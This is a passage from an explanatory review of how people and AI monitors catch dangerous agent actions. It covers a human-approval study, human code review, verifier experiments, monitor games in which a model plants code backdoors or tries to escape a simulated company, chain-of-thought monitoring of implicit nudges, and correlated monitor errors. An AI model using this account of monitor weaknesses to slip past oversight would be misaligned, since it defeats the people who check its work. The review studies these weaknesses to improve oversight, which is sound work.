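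Embrey argues that both conclusions were right by the measure each used. When defects were rare, the inspectors raised their thresholds for calling an item defective, as signal detection theory recommends, so they missed more defects even though *d′* stayed the same. But he faults Baker and Schuck for assuming, without checking, that the scores of good and defective items were equally spread out.

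If the threshold is what changes, a factory can raise detection by changing what inspectors expect. In 1964, Wilkinson proposed planting artificial defects so that real ones would seem less unusual, but he had tried this only in a laboratory monitoring task. Planting defects increases false alarms, so Embrey thinks it suits work in which false alarms do little harm and the planted defects are easy to remove afterwards. In Embrey's experiments, people adjusted to a new defect rate between sessions if they received feedback on their decisions, and within a session if somebody warned them of the change.

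The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory, though not consistently. Fox and Haslegrave studied factory inspectors who looked for faulty screws. Detection rose linearly with the share of faulty screws when the screws lay still, but not when they passed on a conveyor belt, perhaps because the belt's speed mattered more. Earlier laboratory work by Colquhoun suggested that detection depends on the share of items that are defective, not on the number of defects per hour. If so, an agent that starts asking permission for many more harmless actions could cause its user to miss more dangerous ones, even if the number of dangerous ones does not rise.

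### Fatigue

The evidence on fatigue is more mixed. Norman Mackworth showed in the laboratory in 1950 that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes. Two critics argued in 1969 that nobody had demonstrated such a decline in industry. In 1971, Belt gave one group of people both a standard laboratory task and a realistic simulation of factory inspection. Their performance declined on the laboratory task but stayed constant in the simulation, which Belt attributed to greater motivation.

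Embrey expects the laboratory findings to carry over best where defects are rare and simple, the work is unstimulating and the shift is long. Approving an agent's commands all afternoon fits most of that description. See and colleagues give two hours as the recommended limit for continuous visual inspection. They also warn that automation can make attention lapses more likely by turning an active inspector into someone who supervises a machine.

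### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work with an agent in an environment built for the study, and approved or refused the agent's requests to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier that screens commands in Claude Code judged the same commands.

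The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
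| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937. The miss rate would have fallen from 11.0% to 10.4%, but a person would have had to answer every request in every session. If a tester had to confirm each of the classifier's blocks, the pair would have stopped only 137 commands, although testers who knew that the classifier had blocked a command would probably have looked harder at it.

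If the testers' misses and the classifier's were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (1,053 × 0.864 × 0.110), close to the actual 110. The testers would then have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught six (5%). They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been somewhat harder for the testers too, though the correlation between the misses is only about 0.09.

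The testers were not very useful as a second inspector because they missed 86% of the commands, although such a low correlation would normally make a second inspector very useful. Even if their errors had been fully independent of the classifier's, the combined miss rate would have fallen only to 9.5%. People who approve requests without reading them make errors that are nearly independent of the classifier's, but they catch almost nothing.

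The correlation is uncertain. If the 1,053 cases were unrelated to one another, a correlation this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If many testers saw the same few commands, one or two of them could account for most of the classifier's misses.

### Why the testers did worse later on

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed level. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could the mechanism in Harris's experiment, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. To tell these explanations apart, the vendor would have had to record how often testers refused harmless requests. If those refusals also declined, the testers may have become more lenient, and if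 not, they had become worse at recognizing danger.

Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest. In any case, the decline accounts for only a small part of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

The comparison between people and the classifier is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's 89% probably doesn't come from indiscriminate blocking, since its false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic is about 0.4%. For people, the nearest available figure is that Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, their *d′* was about 0.8. If they refused only one in 200, it was about 1.5,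 still far below the 3.6 of the classifier in the running example. Leniency alone therefore probably doesn't explain the testers' poor result.

Several features of the study limit how far its figures apply elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistaken approval could not destroy anything they cared about. People might be more careful with their own work, or less careful after months of approving harmless requests. Every planted command was also clearly dangerous, so the study could not measure the advantage a person has when the danger depends on what the user intended. For example, when an agent proposes to delete old branches from a server, the user knows which branches they meant, but the classifier has to infer it. Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before it began making the classifier the default for many subscribers. These weaknesses could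 change both detection rates considerably, but they seem unlikely to eliminate the gap between 14% and 89%.

### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but only 61% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, according to Anthropic. Neither figure measures accuracy, because most requests are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan to get something else. Still, the difference is what we would expect from the experiments on rarity. Users have more reason to read a plan than a command, because they often find something to change in a plan and rarely find a reason to refuse a command.

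Many users have arranged not to see the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These choices reduce *κ*, the share of dangerous actions that reach the human inspector. The testers in the study saw the dangerous command, so people in ordinary use could have an even lower overall detection rate.

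### Checking an agent's finished work

People have more time when they review finished work, and they do better, though still not well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had a silent defect, which the tests did not reveal, in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Rarity can't explain the misses, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third contained a visible one.

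Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. This agrees with Embrey's finding that feedback helps people adjust, although practice may also have contributed. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

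A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 50% of silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Most participants who missed a defect didn't realize it. In 79% of these cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. This is a problem for any scheme that sends a second inspector only the items the first is unsure about. See tried such a scheme with the foil tabs, using a second inspector to recheck those that the first had judged with low or medium confidence, and her early results suggested that this might help. In the coding study, the same rule would have sent only about a fifth of the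 missed defects to a second inspector. Time was more informative than confidence. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, though part of the difference must be the time spent on the repair.

Showing people more of what the agent did may not help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. Participants in the first study could follow every step, with screenshots. Yet in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, the person and the agent together reached a wrong answer.

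For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved, though 12 participants were too few to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. The researchers also noticed that people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable.

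## Experiments in which AI models check the work of other models

People who approve an agent's requests miss many dangerous ones because they stop reading them. A monitor model processes everything it receives, so its misses have other causes, which may include being weaker than the model it checks. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have varied the strength of both models and the time and information given to the monitor.

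### Why a weaker checker might work, and why it might not

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large number's prime factors, which are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them together. This advantage holds less strictly for code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI post, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that writing a correct change to a program often requires a broad search, while showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes only a few targeted checks.

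This argument holds only if there is a shortcut for checking the answer. Without one, the checker may have to solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues found that AI verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were given. On harder problems, the verifiers' own answers were wrong more often, which led them to reject correct answers. In the hard group of problems, 39% of these mistaken rejections involved an error in the verifier's own solution.

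The main argument against weak checkers, raised in the first section, is that a strong model's remaining faults may be the ones a weak model is least able to understand.

### Stronger producers make less obvious mistakes

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4o, each answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge samples of the others' answers. The errors in those answers were the models' own rather than planted.

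One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so a difference in the problems is unlikely to explain the drop. Weak models contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong models overlooked something early, such as a possible case, and then reasoned consistently from that mistake. These models are now old, but the pattern also held for reasoning models and for a much larger Qwen model.

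Checking can therefore improve a stronger model's results surprisingly little. Suppose a weak model is wrong 50% of the time and a strong one 20%, and the verifier catches their errors at the rates above and never rejects a right answer. Among the accepted answers, 24% of the weak model's and 17% of the strong model's are wrong, so the difference between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to seven. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, where GPT-4o's checks cut the difference between a smaller and a larger Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5.

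Strong models might make their work easier for a weaker monitor to check by showing their reasoning clearly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial reasoning from 12 models to two much smaller ones and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in helping them. More accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39), though Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. A model's helpfulness partly predicted how well weak monitors could check its reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less informative where the reasoning depended on facts.

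### Producers that try to deceive the checker

In those experiments the producers made honest mistakes. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set models against each other in four games in which one model, called Houdini, tries to get past a checker, called the guard. They gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven.

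The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the guard's.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | With four other villagers, identify a secret killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
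| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a player choosing at random almost never wins the other games.

These figures are also indirect estimates, taken from trend lines fitted to the games. They allow for intermediate guards, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and the estimates use the number of steps that works best.

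Backdoor Code most closely resembles code review, but it provides little evidence that a larger capability gap makes faults harder to detect. To win, Houdini had to write a backdoor that passed the program's normal tests, produced a wrong result on a chosen input and escaped the guard's notice. Stronger models won more often as Houdini because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the guard than those of weaker models. Even against the weakest guards, the strongest models did not win much more than half the time.

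In Debate and Wargames, stronger guards did better, while the opponent's strength made little difference. The capability gap between them is therefore too crude a measure on its own, because the same gap could come from a weak guard or a strong opponent.

### What a stronger checker adds

A developer who finds a cheap monitor inadequate will probably try a better model first. Zhou and colleagues found that this usually helps, because models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging answers. On problems of medium difficulty the relationship was close to a straight line. On hard mathematics problems it flattened out at a balanced accuracy of about 65%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of right answers accepted, so guessing scores 50%.)

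They also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers that filter other models' answers. GPT-4o's advantage almost disappeared when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when a strong model had written the answers. A developer could use the cheap verifier in those cases, but only because neither verifier helped much. Each raised the share of right answers by at most about ten percentage points.

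Better instructions sometimes improve monitoring more than a better model does. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine AI monitors scored 30 to 49 points below the best score possible with the information they had, which a 20-line program could reach. The more capable monitors were not detectably closer to it, though with nine models only a large effect would have been detectable. The same models scored at least 99.7% when they were told what to compare, so they were able to make the check but had not worked out which check was needed.

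A monitor can't detect a problem that leaves no evidence in the text it reads. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect when a nudge has changed the model's answer. When the nudge was implicit, five versions of the monitor, with different models and prompts, detected between 4% and 23% of cases in one setting and between 14% and 20% in another. Counting a case as detected if any of the five flagged it raised the figures only to 27% and 21%. The same combination detected 88% and 62% when the nudge was explicit. The original monitor was GPT-5, so a weak monitor is unlikely to explain the low detection rates.

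### Less thinking time, or no model at all

A developer can also save money by limiting how much the monitor reasons. Trębacz and colleagues took defects that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, and measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different reasoning budgets. GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious defects even with a small fraction of the tokens that the code's author had used. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms and made the model's confidence more accurate.

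The reviewer found fewer of the known defects in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its detection rate on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. A low budget is therefore riskier for AI-written code, which AI monitors increasingly have to check. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed Codex's code, so a gap in general ability can't explain the lower detection rate.

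The detection rates in this experiment are probably too high, because the test contained only defects that somebody had already found. Suppose the earlier reviewer had found 60% of all defects, and the new reviewer finds 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. The measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate would be 66%. The test also could not count any defects that the new reviewer found but everyone else had missed.

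Giving the reviewer less context also saves time, but the loss of accuracy is clearer. GPT-5 raised many false alarms when it saw only the changed lines. When it could read the whole project and run code, it raised fewer and caught more critical defects.

The cheapest monitors use no language model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes one that applies a few fixed rules to the record of an agent's work. For example, it withholds the answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor takes about seven microseconds, while the agent takes several seconds.

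Withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong ones released, so Gurram compared the monitor with random choice. The monitor withheld the agent's answers to 186 of 475 tasks with known answers. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong when it did them without the monitor. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. The monitor withheld about 30% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, so doing the opposite of what it recommended would have been better. The exact numbers are uncertain because the agent's answers varied between runs.

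This failure was partly due to the rules. The rule about numbers also flagged numbered lists and parts of dates. None of the rules could detect a result that the agent had invented without calling a tool, because there was no tool output to compare it with. And if the agent asked a tool about the wrong city, the call ran without an error.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the monitor helped. That version compared answers with reference texts, most of which described the task without giving the right answer. By that standard, the monitor reduced wrong answers from 56% of tasks to 33%, though withholding answers at random would have reduced them to 37%. Gurram withdrew the claim after checking the answers against what the tools should have returned.

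Simple programs can still be useful monitors if they are designed for that purpose. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examined programs that AI models had written for tasks such as the video game Seaquest. The checks that a model had built into its own program flagged 48% of failing cases and 23% of working ones. When asked for a separate monitor, the same model wrote one that flagged 75% of failing cases and 8% of working ones.

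### When a pass is not good enough

A monitor can be better than nothing and still be too weak to justify accepting any output. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) collected 720 patches for 360 reported issues in Python projects. For each issue, one patch had passed a set of automatic tests and one had failed, so half were defective. Four reviewers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex) estimated the probability that each patch would fail. A separate monitor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also scored each patch. Ordinary code then combined the reviewer's estimate with the monitor's score and applied the threshold described earlier, *F*/(*E* + *F*).

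If accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. On the 200 issues reserved for testing, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches, depending on the reviewer. It lost between 0.69 and 0.85 units per issue, compared with 1 unit for rejecting both patches. These figures imply that between 37% and 44% of the accepted patches were defective, a modest improvement on 50%.

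If accepting a bad patch costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The pipeline then accepted nothing. The monitor's own error rates show how far it was from the target. When Kudum and colleagues reduced its score to "warning" or "clear", it gave a warning for 54.5% of bad patches and cleared 65% of good ones. The probability that a cleared patch was defective was therefore

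0.5 × 0.455 / (0.5 × 0.455 + 0.5 × 0.65) ≈ 41%

To bring this below 1/11 without changing its false-alarm rate, the monitor would need a miss rate below 6.5%, instead of 45.5%.

The base rate of defects matters as much as the monitor here. If only 5% of patches were defective and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only 7.6% of the patches it flagged would be defective, so the developer should accept every patch. At this cost ratio, the monitor's verdict changes the decision only if the base rate is between about 6% and 12.5%.

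The fast monitor's probabilities were more accurate than those of three of the four reviewers, and adding any of those three to the monitor brought no measurable improvement. The fourth reviewer, GPT-5.5, did better than the monitor, but combining the two gave only a small and uncertain gain.

Kudum and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of telling the reviewer how serious each kind of mistake was and letting it decide, but this information affected its estimate of the risk. Changing the stated ratio of seriousness from one to one to ten to one, along with the threshold that follows from it, moved the reported probability of failure by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average, although the patch and the evidence were the same. Much of this was ordinary variation between calls. In a smaller comparison with repeated identical prompts, the movement beyond that variation was two to seven points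 and was statistically clear for three of the four reviewers.

Three reviewers gave lower probabilities of failure on average when the penalty for a wrong acceptance was higher, which makes acceptance more likely when it is most dangerous. After a "clear" verdict from the monitor, Mistral copied the threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, but never did so when the prompt showed equal penalties. Under the ten-to-one prompt, all four reviewers made worse decisions than rejecting everything, with losses of 1.4 to 3.7 per issue. GPT-5.5, which had given the best probabilities when it wasn't told the penalties, made the worst decisions when it was. Developers should therefore ask a monitor for a probability without mentioning penalties, and use ordinary code to make the decision.

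### Rejecting good work

Monitors often see an agent's account of how it did a task. A convincing account might persuade the monitor to pass bad work, which is partly why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a different problem. They gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets all of a user's requirements or breaks exactly one. The assistant's account of its work ranged from none at all to a detailed list of steps. In the most elaborate version, the assistant falsely claimed to have double-checked the requirement it had broken.

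The models caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors, regardless of how detailed the account was. But when the customer reviews given as evidence didn't name the restaurant, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Discrimination, measured by *d′*, hardly changed, so the models had mainly become more willing to flag errors. The false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models, but from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, which was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Labelling each review with its restaurant lowered Qwen's rate to 65%.

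The detailed account reduced misses from 1.4% to zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that it is worth including only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming half of the recommendations are wrong. If 1% were wrong, a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad.

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (2026), Tacke, Busch and colleagues had one AI agent write mathematical models of how materials such as rubber and skin deform. A second agent checked each one against nine physical laws and returned it for correction if it seemed to break any. Both agents ran on the same language model. Numerical tests then showed which of the released material models obeyed the laws.

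| | Sound, with Claude Opus 4.7 | Sound, with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 90% | 47% |
| Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector that can run the numerical tests | 93% | 83% |

Without the tests, 97% of the material models that the Opus inspector flagged were sound, as were 95% of those it passed, so a flag was no evidence of a fault. Tacke and colleagues regard the false alarms as desirable caution, and many are to be expected when about 90% of the models are good. But that base rate does not explain why the flagged models were faulty no more often than the passed ones. Only one of the few dozen flagged models that they tested was faulty, so the inspector may have had some slight ability that the sample was too small to reveal. The rise from 90% to 95% amounts to about six models out of 120 and could easily be chance.

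Kimi's inspector was right in 63% of its flags, but about half of the models Kimi produced were faulty, so random flags would have been right about half the time. The numerical tests helped Kimi a lot. With Opus, they removed most of the false alarms but did not raise the share of released models that were sound. The same tests were used to determine which models were sound, so an inspector that always ran all of them and followed the results would have made no mistakes. Tacke and colleagues had told the inspectors to use the tests only when unsure. Kimi ran either all of them or none. Opus usually ran one or two, and sometimes skipped a test because it was wrongly confident that the model obeyed the relevant law.

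### What these tests cannot show about rare defects

Experimenters plant errors and balance their test sets because natural samples usually contain too few errors to measure a miss rate. Anyone who knows the real base rate of errors can then recalculate what share of flags will be correct.

But a balanced set of this size can't show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough when defects are rare. Kudum and colleagues tested their pipeline on 200 good patches. Even if a monitor had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 1.5%. If 0.1% of patches were defective, that rate would produce 15 false alarms for every defective patch.

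The selection of cases also matters. Kudum and colleagues kept only issues with one successful patch and one failed patch, which excluded easy issues that the agent always solved and hard issues that it never solved. Accepting any patch for those hard issues is a mistake, and if they are also hard for the monitor to judge, its miss rate on them could be well above the rate measured on the balanced set.

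Planted errors raise a further doubt, because whoever plants them decides how visible they are. Chen and colleagues always included a review that revealed the broken requirement, and they point out that their result doesn't extend to hidden errors. The detection rate was 99% in their study, while Zhou and colleagues measured 17% on a strong model's own mistakes. The two studies used different tasks and monitors, so planting alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, a difference this large could matter in practice. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are defective, a monitor that catches 99% of defects misses one, and a monitor that catches 17% misses 83.

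Telling a monitor that defects are rare may also make it more lenient, much as experience with rare defects does to human inspectors. When Kudum and colleagues told their reviewers that 10% of patches fail, instead of 50%, the reviewers' estimated probabilities of failure fell by 9 to 24 percentage points. Estimates should fall if the stated rate is correct, but a miss rate measured with one prompt may not hold after a developer adds the real base rate to that prompt.

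## Experiments on shared errors and on passing doubtful cases to a stronger checker

Most experiments so far tested one monitor at a time. A second monitor helps only if it catches defects that the first misses. In 2026, several groups measured how often models make the same mistakes. Others tested cascades, in which a very cheap monitor passes its doubtful cases to a stronger one.

### Proving a shared error without an answer key

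When two monitors both pass an output, normally only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the right answer. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72 has contradicted itself. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

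The share of pairs in which this happens, called the *consistency floor*, is a lower limit on the rate of false agreement, which is how often both models accept a false claim. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim, the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer without labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that a higher floor can't be derived from the unlabelled verdicts without an assumption about which claims are true.

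They tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on material that included simple facts, popular misconceptions and film reviews. On average, two models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims, largely because the models tended to say yes. With stricter thresholds that removed this tendency, the figure was 13.3%. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, while the provable floor was only 2% to 11%.

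The floor is least useful for monitors that answer consistently, which are the ones a developer would most like to have. They rarely contradict themselves, so the test misses almost all of their shared errors. A developer can learn from a high floor, without any labels, that two monitors share many errors, but a floor of zero doesn't show that they fail independently.

People often suggest making errors more independent by taking the second model from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false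 agreement, and the models' individual error rates account for the rest, so a reduction in correlation of this size would by itself lower false agreement by about one percentage point. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more from testing the two monitors together than from knowing which families they come from.

These models judged fixed claims, not each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks what another has written.

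### How much a second model catches

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends judging a second checker by how often it misses the errors that the first checker missed, because its overall accuracy can be misleading. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report figures that allow a rough estimate of this rate. They had AI judges choose the better of two answers from the RewardBench benchmark. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07.

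The table shows what these correlations imply for a leading model that is wrong 8% of the time.

| Second judge | Correlation | Share of the first judge's errors it catches | Answers on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, wrong 8% of the time | 0.56 | 40% | 6% |
| Small open-weight model, wrong 34% of the time | 0.07 | 55% | 35% |

Compared with a judge as good as the leading model, the small model catches more errors, but only because it disagrees with the leading model on more than a third of all answers. If a strong reviewer settles every disagreement, the small model creates more than five times as much work. The leading model is wrong in only about one in eight of its disagreements with the small model, compared with half of its disagreements with the equally good judge. Low correlation alone therefore doesn't make a weak model a good second checker.

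Hossain and colleagues express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of judges, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the actual number of judges and *ρ* is their average correlation. Their ten judgments from five open-weight models, each used with two prompts, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models were equivalent to 1.4. The formula measures the variance of the average vote, not its accuracy. A panel of 11 models, strong and weak, had an effective size of 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second dataset, about safety, where the leading models were not much better than the others, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

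Shared information can matter as much as shared training. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them exploited a source of evidence that several monitors relied on. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. Independence also fails if the producer's outputs come to depend on what the checker accepts.

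### Whether better models share more errors

Two 2025 studies, both summarized in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), suggest that models' errors overlap more as the models improve. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

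The results from Hossain and colleagues also fit this pattern. The correlation between models' errors was 0.56 among the three leading models, 0.42 among three Gemini models, and about 0.20 among the open-weight models. On the safety dataset, however, the Gemini models were no more accurate than the open-weight models, and their errors were about as correlated.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. But forecasting exaggerates the overlap, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, every well-informed forecaster will be far off in the same direction without having overlooked anything.

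Mistakes in the answer key could also make good judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose that 5% of the RewardBench labels were wrong and that the judges' real mistakes were completely independent. A judge that was actually wrong 3.3% of the time would appear to be wrong 8% of the time, because it would be marked wrong on nearly every mislabelled item. So would the other judges, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.56, the same as the measured value. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation among the open-weight judges hardly changed. But those judges are wrong about a third of the time, so a few bad labels have little effect on their correlation.

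Gorbett and colleagues counted contradictions, which don't depend on an answer key, and also found correlated errors on simple factual statements that had almost no labelling mistakes. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of 14 competent systems whose errors were concentrated on the same 141 situations. Shared errors are therefore real, but the evidence that they grow with capability is weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

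### Probes as the first stage

Probes are the cheapest first stage for a cascade. Kramár and colleagues tested theirs on users' requests for help with cyberattacks, so the error rates may be different on a model's outputs.

The long requests in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of each request was harmless code, with a harmful request placed before, after or inside it. The probes in the table were not trained on texts this long. "Conversations" are exchanges in which the harmful purpose becomes clear only after several turns.

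| Monitor | Missed, short requests | Missed, conversations | Missed, long requests | False alarms, long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, average with learned weights | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 30.5% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
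| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 27.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The plain average fails on long texts because it dilutes the evidence. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token text. Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a long harmless text is more likely to contain a token that the probe scores as suspicious, so false alarms rise. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest result was a good compromise. Training a probe directly on long texts worked slightly better on them, with 1.3% misses and 1.2% false alarms, but made training 22 times as expensive.

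The ten-token probe missed as few harmful short requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash but twice as many harmful conversations. It also raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, compared with 0.3% for Flash. These requests came from a different Google product than the probe's training data. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only about 12% of the probe's flags on short requests would be correct, so blocking everything it flagged would mostly stop harmless work.

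Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with a language model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

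Sending more requests to the language model eventually made the results worse. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than Flash as the second stage at any level of spending. Escalating a case helps only if the second stage is more likely than the first to judge that case correctly, and the probe's score alone doesn't show whether it is.

### Choosing cases by the benefit of escalating them

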